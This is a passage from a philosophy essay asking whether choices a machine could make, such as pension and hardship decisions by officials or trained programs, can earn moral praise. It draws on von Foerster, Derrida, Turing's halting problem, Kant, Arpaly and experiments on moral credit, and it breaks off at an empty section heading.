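Derrida's dilemma also leaves out the most common case, where good reasons support a decision without guaranteeing that it is right. The official grants the waiver because the son is ill and the job may not last the winter. Those reasons would count in other people's cases too, but they don't prove her right, so she is neither improvising nor calculating. Derrida could reply that this makes her decision legitimate, but that justice requires more. But if nobody can ever be known to have achieved justice in this sense, it is a strange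 standard for deciding whether an official deserves credit. A more modest version of his point still holds, that somebody who applies a rule without considering the person in front of them has done less than they should.

Stingl de Vasconcelos Guedes and Belcredi, in *Distinction-Based Consulting and Decisions*, tell a story from Vienna that fits this modest version well. The city requires dogs in public places to wear a muzzle or be on a leash. A 99-year-old woman could no longer walk her dog, which was 18, blind and toothless, so every day she stood in her doorway at the end of a dead-end street while it wandered outside for a few minutes. Two police officers told her to pay a 29-euro fine on the spot. She didn't understand and didn't pay, and some weeks later she received a bill for 400 euros, about half her monthly pension.

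The law clearly required the dog to be on a leash, but hardly anyone will think that this excuses the officers. The story also causes trouble for the paper's own argument. Stingl de Vasconcelos Guedes and Belcredi use von Foerster's postulate to argue that machines only calculate, while people can really decide, but the officers in this story were people and they only calculated.

Others have applied Derrida to automation more directly. *Nevermore Algorithmic Justice* (2024) argues that law is just only if somebody makes it anew in each judgment, and that automated decisions prevent this by preserving the status quo and leaving no room to contest it. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can now sound like a judge but disputes that it can take over a judge's role. The worry about contesting decisions is serious when a benefits office automates its hardship files and abolishes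 appeals, but less so if a debtor can still take her case to a person who can change the outcome.

### Four things that step 2 runs together

Even if von Foerster and Derrida were right about people who follow rules, step 2 would need a further claim about machines. "A machine could do it" suggests several things that are easy to confuse. For any type of question, we can ask:

- Is the answer fixed? It is if the rules and the facts leave only one correct answer, even if nobody knows what it is.
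- Is the answer computable? It is if some finite list of mechanical instructions would give the correct answer in every case, with no limit on time or memory.
- Can a machine find it in practice? It can if somebody could build a machine that reliably reached an acceptable answer soon enough to be useful.
- Does a machine find it now?

Pension decisions satisfy the first three conditions but fail the fourth in an office that still keeps paper files. In chess, by contrast, the rules fix whether White can always force a win, and a machine could in principle compute the answer by checking every possible line of play. There are far too many lines for any machine to finish this search, but machines play superbly without the answer.

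An answer can be fixed without being computable, though this is harder to see. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions. As far as anyone knows, it can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, given enough time. Turing proved that, for some perfectly clear questions, no such machine can give the answer in every case.

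The best-known example is the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The problem is to find a single method that determines, for any program and any input, which will happen. People usually credit Turing with proving that no such method exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear in his paper and that he designed his machines to run forever. He did prove, among other things, that no method can always determine whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is nearly the same result. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the later proof grew out of his ideas.

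The argument is short. Suppose somebody has written a perfect tester that can always say whether a program will stop. We could then use it to build a contrary program, which works like this:

1. It takes the text of any program as its input.
2. It asks the tester whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the tester says yes, the contrary program goes into an endless loop. If the tester says no, it stops.

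Now we give the contrary program its own text. The program runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever. Either way the tester is wrong, so a perfect tester can't exist.

Yet a program's instructions and input fix whether it stops, and we can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the difficulty lies with programs that don't stop, because after a year of waiting we still can't tell whether the program will stop tomorrow. They add that most yes-or-no problems have no program that solves them, because there are only as many possible programs as whole numbers, while the number of yes-or-no problems is a larger infinity.

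A machine can also be very useful on a problem that isn't computable, such as telling whether any given program will eventually stop. A program with no loops or jumps will certainly stop, and a simple checker can detect this. Other checkers can recognise many common kinds of endless loop. No checker will be right about every program, but a software company may need only one that works on nearly all of the programs its staff write. Machines can therefore handle some uncomputable problems well enough in practice, though they can't handle every computable one.

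The halting problem is undecidable in Turing's sense but has no moral weight of its own. Nobody chooses who to become by working out whether a program will stop, so von Foerster can't have meant this kind of undecidability when he said that we are free only with undecidable questions. Still, somebody's fate can depend on such a question. Englert and colleagues imagine a villainess who installs new control software on a railway, claims to have reformed, and hands over the complete code. A robot has to keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if none would. One choice is clearly right and all the information is available, but the researchers prove that no algorithm can always find the right choice.

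They are careful not to say that a human guard would do better. Their proof rules out a robot that is right every time, but no human guard is either. The moral weight in the example comes from the workers on the track and the possible injustice of holding an innocent woman. That weight would be just as great if the code were ten lines long and anyone could check it.

Englert and colleagues also describe a simpler case in which the right answer is out of reach. A villainess is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and a bystander could stop her by shooting. But the switch has rusted solid, so she can't do any harm and the shot would injure her for nothing. These facts make it wrong to shoot, but the bystander can't know them from where he stands, and a faster computer wouldn't help him.

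### Credit for an answer that was already fixed

Von Foerster's lecture cited Fermat's Last Theorem as a decidable question that the most brilliant minds had failed to answer. Some square numbers are the sum of two other squares, as when 9 and 16 make 25. According to the theorem, this never happens with cubes, fourth powers or any higher powers of positive whole numbers. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, a few years after the lecture.

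Wiles earned enormous credit for proving a theorem whose truth was already fixed. Von Foerster's postulate implies that he didn't decide anything, which is correct in the sense that he didn't choose to make the theorem true. But people praised him for finding out that it was true and showing why, and the theorem's truth didn't make it inevitable that he would.

Fermat's Last Theorem also shows why it is risky to ask whether a single decision is computable. A simple program could try one set of numbers after another and stop if it found a counterexample. The theorem is true exactly if that program runs forever, so a perfect halting tester could have settled the matter by examining a few lines of code. But this single question is trivially computable, because either a program that always prints "true" or one that always prints "false" gives the right answer. Computability is a useful idea only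 for a whole class of questions. The official decides one file at a time, but calling her decision about the woman with the sick son computable means nothing until we say which class of files it belongs to.

Credit for a proof is mostly not moral credit. A vain and spiteful man could have proved the same theorem, and mathematicians would have admired the proof just as much. So the example doesn't establish that anyone can earn moral merit by finding an answer that was already fixed. But it does show that the common inference from "the answer was fixed" to "the person who found it deserves nothing" is bad.

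Suppose we change the pension case so that the man's record is missing six years of contributions because a former employer misspelled his name. The official notices that the dates look odd, spends two lunch breaks telephoning the company's successor, and finds the missing years. The regulations entitled him to the pension all along, and nobody who knew the facts could lawfully have decided otherwise. Yet if she did this because she cared whether an old man got what the state owed him, she deserves some moral praise. The rule was just as strict in the original case, where she did only the least she owed him.

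### What a person still answers for

Sweeting thinks von Foerster was wrong to treat responsibility as all or nothing, so that we have it for undecidable questions but not for decidable ones. On Sweeting's account, a person who answers a decidable question is responsible for whether their answer is correct, though not for what the correct answer is. They are also responsible for choosing to answer, since they could refuse the question or resign. And because a framework has authority over people only if they accept it, they have some responsibility for accepting it.

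Sweeting illustrates this with a professional code of practice. A nurse who works under a code is responsible only for following it, while the people who wrote it are responsible for its contents, since they could have written something else. If the nurse comes to believe that the code harms patients, she can leave, protest or try to get it changed, and once she knows this, carrying on as before is partly her own choice. Sweeting makes the same point about geometry. At school the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but only because everyone has adopted Euclid's assumptions without saying so. Someone who learns that the sum is different in other geometries and then goes back to Euclid's assumptions has chosen them.

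People can sometimes reopen a question that a rule seems to have settled. The police in Montreal had no right to strike, so during a long dispute over their pensions they came to work in brightly coloured trousers. The uniform code still specified what they should wear, but they no longer treated it as settling the question.

On this account, the two officers in Vienna applied the leash law correctly, but that is the least important thing they are responsible for. They are also responsible for choosing to press the matter with a confused woman of 99 and for treating the law as the only consideration. People would have praised them for letting her off with a friendly word, even though the law would have been just as clear.

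It is easy to exaggerate an official's responsibility for the framework. A junior clerk with three children can't resign over every regulation she dislikes, and it would be unfair to hold her as responsible for the pension age as the minister who set it. Sweeting partly concedes this, admitting that people who have to act can't keep questioning the assumptions behind their assumptions. How much a person answers for a framework presumably depends on how much they could do about it. But the responsibility for being correct, which matters most for merit, doesn't depend on this. If an official can be blamed for getting a pension wrong through carelessness, it is hard to see why she could never deserve credit for taking great care to get it right.

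### Systems that learn from examples

A defender of step 2 could still hope that machines handle only rule-fixed questions, even if people can earn some credit for answering them. This belief was natural when programmers had to write out every instruction. To automate pensions, somebody turned the regulations into a list of conditions for the machine to check. Doing the same for hardship waivers would have required a definition of hardship, which the regulations lack.

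Programmers no longer need a written definition of hardship. They can train a program on the old hardship files and the officials' decisions. The program starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings and produces a verdict on each file. A training procedure repeatedly compares these verdicts with the officials' and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the errors. If the training goes well, the program will also give acceptable verdicts on new files.

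A defender may answer that the trained program is itself a rule, since with its settings frozen it always gives the same verdict on the same file. But as with the computers that played checkers, this determines only the machine's output, and step 2 needs a rule that determines the correct answer. The regulations determine what the man with the pension claim should get, so an official who departs from them has made a mistake. The trained program does not determine what counts as hardship. If it refuses a waiver to a woman who is plainly destitute, the sensible conclusion is that the program is wrong.

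Suppose the office trains two programs on the same files but with different initial settings. Their verdicts match in nearly every case, but for the woman with the sick son, one program returns the verdict that she should repay and the other that she shouldn't. Experienced officials find both verdicts equally acceptable. If a rule had fixed one correct answer, one of the programs would have to be mistaken. It is more natural to say that the regulations left the case open and the two programs decided it differently. Machines can therefore do the task in practice even though no rule fixes the answer.

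Von Foerster (2003), in *For Niklas Luhmann*, explains how a machine built entirely by rule can behave in ways that nobody can work out from outside. He distinguishes trivial machines from non-trivial ones. A trivial machine always responds to the same input in the same way. If it adds two to every number, a five always produces a seven. A non-trivial machine has inner states that change as it works, so the same input may produce a different output next time. Von Foerster's colleague Ross Ashby built a small one, with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, and asked some graduate students to figure out overnight how it worked. They were still trying at six in the morning, and Ashby later told them that there were 10<sup>126</sup> possibilities.

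Von Foerster concluded that nobody could ever work out such a machine, which overstates the difficulty. The answer to a good question rules out many possibilities at once, and if every answer eliminated three quarters of those that remained, about 210 questions would be enough. But he was right that we can know a machine follows rules and still have no idea what it will do. A trained program with frozen settings counts as trivial in his sense, since it always gives the same output for the same input, and one that keeps learning from new files does not. In both cases, the official can't learn what counts as hardship from the rules inside the machine.

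Lindia (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Past*, argues that algorithms preserve both the prejudices programmers build into their structure and those in the examples they are trained on. If officials in the 1990s were harder on single mothers, a program trained on their old files will probably be hard on them too. The program also picks up the officials' good judgment. When it handles the sick son sensibly, that is partly because many officials thought carefully about many sick children when no rule told them what to do. The program could not have succeeded without the judgment that went into those decisions, yet by Step 2 we would conclude from its success that necessity had fixed them all along.

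The office could still make step 2 true by decreeing that hardship now means whatever the program classifies as hardship. Every hardship case would then have one correct answer, leaving the official nothing to settle. But someone would have chosen to issue that decree, and no program would have forced them to. As Sweeting puts it, invoking a framework exports the undecidability to the choice of the framework.

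### Whether merit can expire

What machines can do changes from year to year. If a decision loses its moral merit once a machine can make it, then merit must also change over time, and it isn't obvious how.

Chess is a good test because machines have overtaken people at it. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and by 2026 a free program on an ordinary phone could beat any human player. Suppose a woman found a brilliant queen sacrifice in a tournament in 1985, after forty minutes' thought, and a modern program finds the same move in under a second. It is hard to believe that a program written decades later shows she never deserved credit for the move. It is just as hard to believe that she deserved credit and then lost it, because engineers she never met would have taken it away without changing anything about what she did.

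A defender can avoid both results by adding a date, so that a move earns no credit if it is found after machines became able to find it. Her sacrifice then keeps its credit because she played it before that date. But it is hard to say which date matters. It might be when a machine in a laboratory first found such moves, when one beat the world champion, or when ordinary players could afford one. If another player finds an equally good sacrifice the day after the chosen date, with the same effort and no help, the rule denies her credit even though her thinking is no worse than it would have been two days earlier.

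Chess players still give credit for moves that a machine could find. They admire a fine combination by a human player, and tournaments forbid players to consult a program during a game. That ban would make little sense if such moves deserved no credit. When a player secretly checks his phone, he makes a move that an honest player might have made, and people object because he didn't find it himself. The credit for a good move is mostly for skill, although the blame for cheating is moral.

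Medical diagnosis is a harder case, because here machines do seem to change what people deserve. By 2026, programs could read some kinds of scan about as well as specialists and could outscore doctors on some collections of difficult written cases. On a ward, though, somebody has to notice that a patient looks worse than yesterday and ask the right questions before there is anything to type in. But suppose a program reliably identifies a certain rare infection from routine blood results.

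In 1985, before any such program existed, a doctor stays at the hospital until two in the morning, reading old journals because she is worried about a patient, and identifies the infection just in time. She deserves a great deal of credit. In 2026, a doctor with the same patient has the program on his desk. He ignores it because he enjoys a puzzle, stays up until two with the journals and reaches the same diagnosis. He works as hard as she did and is just as clever, but he leaves the patient untreated for nine hours for his own amusement. Most people would think he deserved blame.

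This supports part of the defender's view, since the existence of a machine can reduce the credit for doing something without it. The credit falls because the program changed what the second doctor ought to do for his patient, and necessity plays no part in the explanation. The telephone similarly changed what someone should do on finding a house on fire. Running three miles to fetch the fire brigade was heroic in 1850, but anyone who ran past a working telephone to do it today would be blamed for the delay.

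The credit a person deserves therefore depends on what she had available and knew about at the time. Only the last of the four questions about machines, whether one does the task now, corresponds to this, and even that question is too broad, because a machine may do the task in one hospital and not in another. A doctor in a remote clinic in 2026, with no program and a poor telephone line, may read the same journals until the same hour and for the same reason as the doctor in 1985. If so, she deserves just as much credit, even if a program at a hospital in the capital identifies the infection every afternoon.

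## What earns moral praise

The doctor in the remote clinic deserves credit partly because she was worried about her patient. If she had read the same journals until two in the morning to win a bet with a colleague, she would have reached the same diagnosis and helped her patient just as much, but few people would praise her morally for it. So the diagnosis alone can't earn the praise. Philosophers have looked instead at the person's reasons, effort and character. They usually discuss this as a question of moral worth, the quality a right act has when someone does it for the right kind of reason.

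### Kant's shopkeeper

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), wrote that a morally good act must conform to the moral law and also be done for the sake of that law. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* quotes his best-known example, a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers. Where there is plenty of trade, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so even a child can safely buy from him. Kant thought that if the shopkeeper is honest only because it is good for business, his honesty has no moral worth.

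Kant thought the motive was easy to identify in cases like this, but much harder when a person also enjoys doing what duty requires. He described a man who helps others because he likes to see them happy, and he denied that such kindness has moral worth, however amiable it is. In Kant's view, if grief then deadens the man's sympathy and he still helps people, purely from duty, his help has moral worth for the first time. Many readers have found this hard to accept and would rather be cared for by the man who enjoys helping.

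Kant explained a separate notion of merit in the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). A person who does exactly what the law can make him do has done what he owes, and he earns neither reward nor punishment. He earns merit by doing more, in accordance with duty, than anyone could compel him to do. The merit is greater when the natural obstacles are large and the duty is weak, as when somebody makes a great sacrifice to rescue a complete stranger.

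By this standard, the official earns no merit for granting the pension, even if she acts purely from respect for duty, because the man could have compelled the office to pay. Giving up two lunch breaks to find his missing contributions is more than her employer could demand, so Kant could allow her some merit for that. He might do so even if she acted out of fondness for old men, since on one reading his notion of merit doesn't require the motive of duty.

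Kant used "merit" for something narrower than deserving moral praise. But in his sense, neither moral worth nor merit depends on whether a device could have produced the same result. A shopkeeper who sets fair prices because it is right deserves no less credit if a machine could set the same prices.

### The right reasons

Many philosophers agree with Kant about the shopkeeper without accepting that duty is the only motive that counts. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly defines the moral worth of an act as the extent to which the person deserves moral praise or blame for it. She thinks the shopkeeper's honesty is in some way accidental, and would be even if the profit motive always led to fair prices. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. On her account, people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons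 that make it right.

Trying to do the right thing isn't enough to earn moral praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He wants to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron intends to do the right thing and does it, but he deserves no credit because his reason is morally irrelevant.

In Mark Twain's novel Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, can't find a flaw in what everyone around him believes, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. Some readers think he is merely soft-hearted. Arpaly reads him as having come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the raft, though he has never put this into words. If that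 is why he can't betray Jim, he acts for the reason that makes it right to help him, and he deserves praise.

Huck is a problem for the rival view, on which merit comes from deliberate judgment. He deliberated badly, and he deserves praise for what he did in spite of it. A defender of the rival view could reply that noticing Jim's humanity was a kind of judgment, but it was hardly deliberate.

One objection to Arpaly is that Huck may deserve neither blame nor praise. He grew up among people who took slavery for granted, so we can't blame him for failing to believe that he should help Jim. But if his act would have been admirable only with that belief, having an excuse for lacking it doesn't earn him praise. This objection seems too strict. A small girl who shares her lunch because her friend is hungry may have no opinion about whether sharing is right, and people think well of her anyway.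 A better objection is that the praise depends on Arpaly's reading of Huck's psychology, and the novel leaves room for other readings.

Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar account. In a passage that Fearnley quotes, Markovits holds that an act is morally worthy if and only if the person's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. She thinks this has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, and counts that against utilitarianism. If an act were right only because it produced the most happiness overall, someone who pulled a girl out of a canal just because she was drowning would seem to earn no praise.

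A person's motives probably can't fully match the reasons for an act if they have to match in strength as well as content. The danger of burning to death justifies a bystander in staying out of a blazing house, but it doesn't require him to. A reason can therefore strongly justify an act while only weakly requiring it, whereas a motive has only one kind of strength, which is how strongly it moves him to act. Markovits could require a match in content alone, but she would then need another way to distinguish a devoted helper from a half-hearted one.

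Critics also object that acts done for the right reasons can still be right by accident. Suppose a man drives a colleague to the hospital because she needs help, but would have helped her just as eagerly to rob its pharmacy. Her need makes it right to give her the lift, yet it seems lucky that he did something right. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that such acts no longer look accidental once we consider conditional reasons. Perhaps her need is a reason to help only if the help wrongs nobody else. If so, a man who would join the robbery isn't moved by that reason.

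Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, argues that a morally worthy act requires both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. Huckleberry Finn has neither when he protects Jim.

*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (Sinhababu 2024) offers a counterexample to the knowledge requirement. William has lent Ava a weapon and is now pounding furiously on her door to get it back. Unsure what to do, Ava texts her rabbi, who is wise about such things, and he answers that she shouldn't return it. William then goes to Beth, who has another of his weapons, and Beth sends the rabbi the same text. By now a thief has stolen the rabbi's phone. The thief chooses a reply by flipping a coin and happens to send the same answer. Both women rightly keep the weapons.

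Ava knows that she is doing right. Beth has a true belief and good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge because it came from a coin flip. Sliwa can give Beth credit for seeking good advice, but has to say that her refusal to return the weapon is worth less than Ava's. Sinhababu thinks the two refusals are worth the same, because the only difference between the women is the thief's coin flip. This seems right, and it counts against the knowledge requirement. By the same reasoning, the official doesn't lose credit merely because an engineer shows that a program reaches her verdict.

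### Effort and character

Nelkin (2016) argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* that how much praise or blame people deserve can depend partly on how difficult the act was and how much they had to sacrifice. Most people would agree that a poor man who gives away a week's wages deserves more praise than a millionaire who gives the same sum.

Yet people who do good effortlessly also seem to deserve a great deal of praise, as Sorensen (2010) notes in *Effort and Moral Worth*. Janette gives to charity easily because her desires are good. Nigel gives only after struggling with something like a phobia of donating. Both seem admirable. Sorensen argues that the effort a person puts in adds to the worth of the act, while the effort she needed to put in takes some away, so Nigel gains credit for struggling but loses some because he needed to struggle.

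*The Relationship Between Effort and Moral Worth* (2014) raises the objection that this model wrongly rewards unnecessary effort. An official who added up every contribution by hand, despite having a calculator on her desk, would work harder than her colleagues but deserve no more praise. Hannah Maslen goes further in the University of Oxford's *Responsibility and Effort*, rejecting the intuition that people who strain to reach a goal deserve more praise than those who find it easy or take a shortcut.

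Arpaly has a good explanation of when difficulty matters. She holds that a person deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern behind the act, and difficulty can be evidence of that strength. A man who goes on helping others through severe grief must care about them a great deal. A man who has to force himself because he dislikes people may struggle just as much, but his struggle shows how little he cares. A woman might also donate on a whim because a charity rang on Sunday morning and her credit card was within reach of the bed. She gives for a good reason, but her concern is so slight that she deserves little praise.

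Arpaly treats character the same way. Steve, a teacher, hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. This is to his credit if it comes from devotion to his students, but not if he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Reliability is only evidence of what a person cares about. A good machine is also reliable, but a program that never misses a pension payment isn't devoted to pensioners.

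### Three officials and one verdict

Suppose three officials each handle the pension case. Ruth is indifferent to the claimant and grants the pension because processing claims is what she does all day. If the minister changed the regulations to exclude everyone with the claimant's surname, she would apply the new rules just as calmly. Marta grants it because she wants an old man to get what the state owes him. Owen grants it because he wants to get home early, and an approval takes one form while a refusal takes three.

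All three reach the correct verdict, and in each case the man gets the same money on the same day. Like Kant's shopkeeper, Owen does the right thing out of self-interest, because he has a train to catch. Fearnley argues that right-reasons accounts should also consider what a person would have done in other circumstances. Owen does badly by that test, since he would have refused the claim if refusals had been quicker. Ruth does perhaps a little better, because she would still have followed the regulations, but her reliability is like Steve's in the fireworks factory. Only Marta acts for the reasons that make the decision right.

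Marta doesn't deserve much praise, because she owes the man his pension and granting it takes very little concern. The officials differ more clearly if six years of contributions are missing. Marta phones the man's old employer, Ruth rejects the claim as incomplete, and Owen has already left.

Now the office installs a program that also grants the pension. This shows that the right verdict doesn't require Marta's concern, but Owen's decision had already shown that. Nobody would say that Marta deserves no praise because Owen also ticked the box, and the program is no better a reason to say so. According to step 3 of the argument from necessity, any choice a machine could make has the same merit regardless of who makes it and why. The cases of the three officials are enough to show that this is wrong.

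Cases like Owen's also pose some difficulty for the rival view. An office where everyone worked like Owen could automate its pension decisions without any loss of merit, so whether people lose merit by handing over decisions depends partly on how they were making them.

### Whether only the motive earns praise

A defender of the argument from necessity can say that Marta's case supports it, because we praise her motive and not her decision. The office may as well automate the decision, he can argue, since she would still be kind. He might cite Mill's claim in *Utilitarianism* that a person's motive affects how we should judge the person but not whether the act was right. Arpaly quotes the same passage and accepts the distinction. If two people give equally to Oxfam, one from compassion and the other because her accountant advised it, their gifts are equally desirable but deserve different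 praise.

We praise Marta for acting on her concern, not just for feeling it. If she felt the same concern but left the man's file in a drawer for six months because she was busy with her novel, she would deserve blame. Moor uses "decision" in a broad sense that includes the weighing beforehand. In that sense, her reasons are part of her decision, so praising her for deciding as she did means praising her for deciding for those reasons.

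The objection is correct about decisions in the narrow sense, since ticking a box, considered apart from any reason for doing so, earns no moral praise. But this is also true of the hardship case and of a surgeon's first cut, so it has nothing to do with necessity or machines.

Marta's concern for pensioners could also lead her to support the program, if it would pay them three weeks sooner. Her decision to hand over the files might then earn more praise than all the grants she used to make. She would get no credit for the program's grants, which she would never see, but a person who cares about pensioners probably wouldn't mind.

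### Mill's automatons and Huxley's clock

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill admits that a person could be led along a good path without ever using his own judgment. He then asks what such a person would be worth as a human being, since it matters what people are like as well as what they do. He thinks it would be a loss to replace even the men and women of his day, whom he considers starved specimens of what human nature could become, with "automatons in human form." He compares human nature to a tree that has to grow in all directions.

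Mill also thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. An official who hands every file to a program may lose the ability to notice when something is wrong with a file. This gives people a reason to keep making some decisions themselves, but it doesn't show that each decision has moral merit, since a person could exercise her judgment for years on mostly selfish decisions.

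Huxley said he would agree to become a clock, wound up every morning, if it meant he would always think and do what was right. He cared only about the freedom to do right and was ready to give up the freedom to do wrong. This seems to reject outright the view that moral praise requires the freedom to do wrong.

As a clock, Huxley would still think as well as act, so his offer is less extreme than it sounds. If the winding makes him see that a debtor is desperate, and he waives her debt because of that, he acts for the right reason. Anyone who agrees with Wolf that people can deserve praise for good acts they couldn't avoid may still praise him. But if the winding makes him waive the debt whatever he thinks, he deserves no more praise than an ordinary clock does for striking twelve. Huxley presumably wouldn't have minded, since he wanted right to be done.

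Huxley's offer is attractive as a way to prevent wrongdoing, but Mill was asking what kind of people would be left. Neither answer supports the claim that a choice a machine could make earns no moral praise.

### What people praise in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people give more credit for decisions that take thought. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) had a little over a hundred students read about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decides quickly, and Nate decides only after long, careful thought. Some students read that both men handed in the wallet, and others read that both kept the money. The first group thought better of Justin than of Nate, and the second group thought worse of him. The students seem to have taken Justin's speed as a sign that he had no doubts.

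In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments using online games played for real money. In one, players could check exactly what helping somebody would cost them before they agreed, or agree without checking. In the other, the researchers measured how long players spent considering the cost. Other players then entrusted more money to those who had helped without calculating, and these helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

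Players were also more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided, so at least some were managing their reputations, as Kant's shopkeeper does. *To Know or Not to Know?* (Capraro and Kuilder, 2016) found that observers expected people who looked at the payoffs to be more selfish, but these people weren't. So it is uncertain how much an uncalculating decision reveals about character, although people clearly think it reveals something.

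*When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (Starmans and Bloom, 2016) reports four studies of how children and adults judge people who do the same right thing, some easily and others after overcoming a desire to do wrong. Children aged three to eight thought better of the person who felt no conflict, while adults thought better of the one who had struggled. *When It's Not Easy to Do the Right Thing* (Zhao and Kushnir, 2023) adapted these stories for 192 children aged four to nine and 193 adults. The adults and the eight- and nine-year-olds gave more credit for a good act that was physically or psychologically difficult. The six- and seven-year-olds did so only when the difficulty was physical.

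These findings give little support to the idea that merit depends on deliberation. The adults in Starmans and Bloom's studies admired resistance to temptation, which a person can manage without thinking about what they ought to do. When researchers studying quick decisions varied how much thought went into a good act, people preferred acts that took less thought.

Handing in a wallet is an easy decision, and an older experiment comes closer to the hardship case. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel, Elson and colleagues (2000) described a hospital director who has to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a large sum of money. Readers admired him most if he quickly chose to save the boy, and thought less of him if he made the same choice after long deliberation. When he instead had to choose between the lives of two boys, readers thought better of him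 if he took his time.

People therefore seem to praise deliberation when a decision warrants it. If a wallet has its owner's name inside, a man who needs an hour to decide what to do with it must be considering something he shouldn't. A director who chose between two dying children in a few seconds wouldn't be taking either of them seriously. This pattern fits Arpaly's view that praise follows moral concern, since concern can lead someone to act quickly or deliberate carefully, depending on the case. It also gives the rival view some support in hard cases. None of these experiments can settle who deserves praise, since people may praise the wrong things. The games also measured trust rather than praise, and we can trust a bank's computer with our savings without admiring it.

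### Whether a machine could act for the right reasons

If merit depends on acting for the right reasons, a machine could earn it only if it could act for reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argued that it can't. They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but their argument is more general. On one common account, acting for a reason means acting because of a belief and a desire. On another, it means treating some fact as counting in favour of the act. They thought machines can do neither, so even a weapon that always picked legitimate targets would never pick them for the right reasons.

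Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue from the example of a sociopathic soldier who follows every order and obeys the laws of war, but never treats the harm he does to other people as a reason against anything. They think an army has some moral reason to send a better-motivated soldier instead, even if both would fire the same shots. The same reason would count against sending a machine, though they allow that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machine would kill fewer civilians.

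One weakness of the comparison is that the sociopath ought to care about his victims and doesn't, while a machine that can't care at all is more like a falling rock, which has no motives to condemn. Robillard (2018) made a related objection in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, arguing that it is incoherent for Purves and his colleagues to treat the weapon as making genuine moral decisions while denying that it could be responsible for them. On his view, the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed the weapon, who can act for good or bad reasons.

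In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) argue that ordinary moral prohibitions don't apply to robots, because robots aren't agents. They conclude that robots should aim at the best consequences, even if people shouldn't always do so. They add that it may still be wrong for people to build such robots. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a robot deserves praise, though we can still ask whether its builders do.

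All of this depends on the claim that machines have no beliefs or desires, which is easier to accept for a pension program than for every possible machine. Arpaly's account sets a fairly low standard in one respect: a machine wouldn't need a theory of ethics, or even to know that it was acting for a moral reason, since Huck didn't know this either. But Arpaly takes moral concern to be a kind of desire. A program trained on old hardship files responds to the son's illness in the sense that removing this detail might change its output. It would respond to the debtor's accent in the same way if the old officials had judged people by their accents, much as Ruth would apply the new regulation about surnames.

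A defender of the program may reply that the official learned her values from other people too, and that she might have become a snob in a worse office. That is true, so the origin of the program's responses can't be the whole difference. Another difference seems to be that the program shows no sign of caring how things turn out for the woman. Some programs can now write a thoughtful paragraph explaining that they recommend a waiver because the son is ill. This is weak evidence of concern, since Owen could write the same paragraph without caring about the woman.

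Nobody has shown that a machine could never have such concern. If a machine did have it, and waived the debt because of it, then a choice that a machine could make would earn praise, and step 3 of the argument from necessity would be false. If no machine ever has it, the program deserves no praise for its verdict, and Marta still deserves her small amount of praise for granting the pension.

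## Judgment under uncertainty

Marta's pension decision was easy, but the rival view, that merit comes from judgment under uncertainty, is mainly about hard decisions. In the hardship case, the official has to decide without knowing whether the woman will keep her job, how ill the son will become or how much trouble counts as hardship.

Lekka-Kowalik (2021), in *Morality in the AI World*, treats every decision as two judgments, the intellect's "this should be done" and the will's "I will do this". A person can conclude that something should be done and still refuse to do it. The decision also can't be deduced from a principle. "Feed the hungry" is sound, but a hungry woman who has just had a stomach operation mustn't eat. In her view, each decision also changes the person who makes it, so somebody who decides on a murder has started to become a murderer before he has hurt anyone.

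If this is right, the official adds something that more information would not have supplied. The rival view's weak point is that it uses "uncertainty" for several conditions that have little in common.

### Kinds of uncertainty

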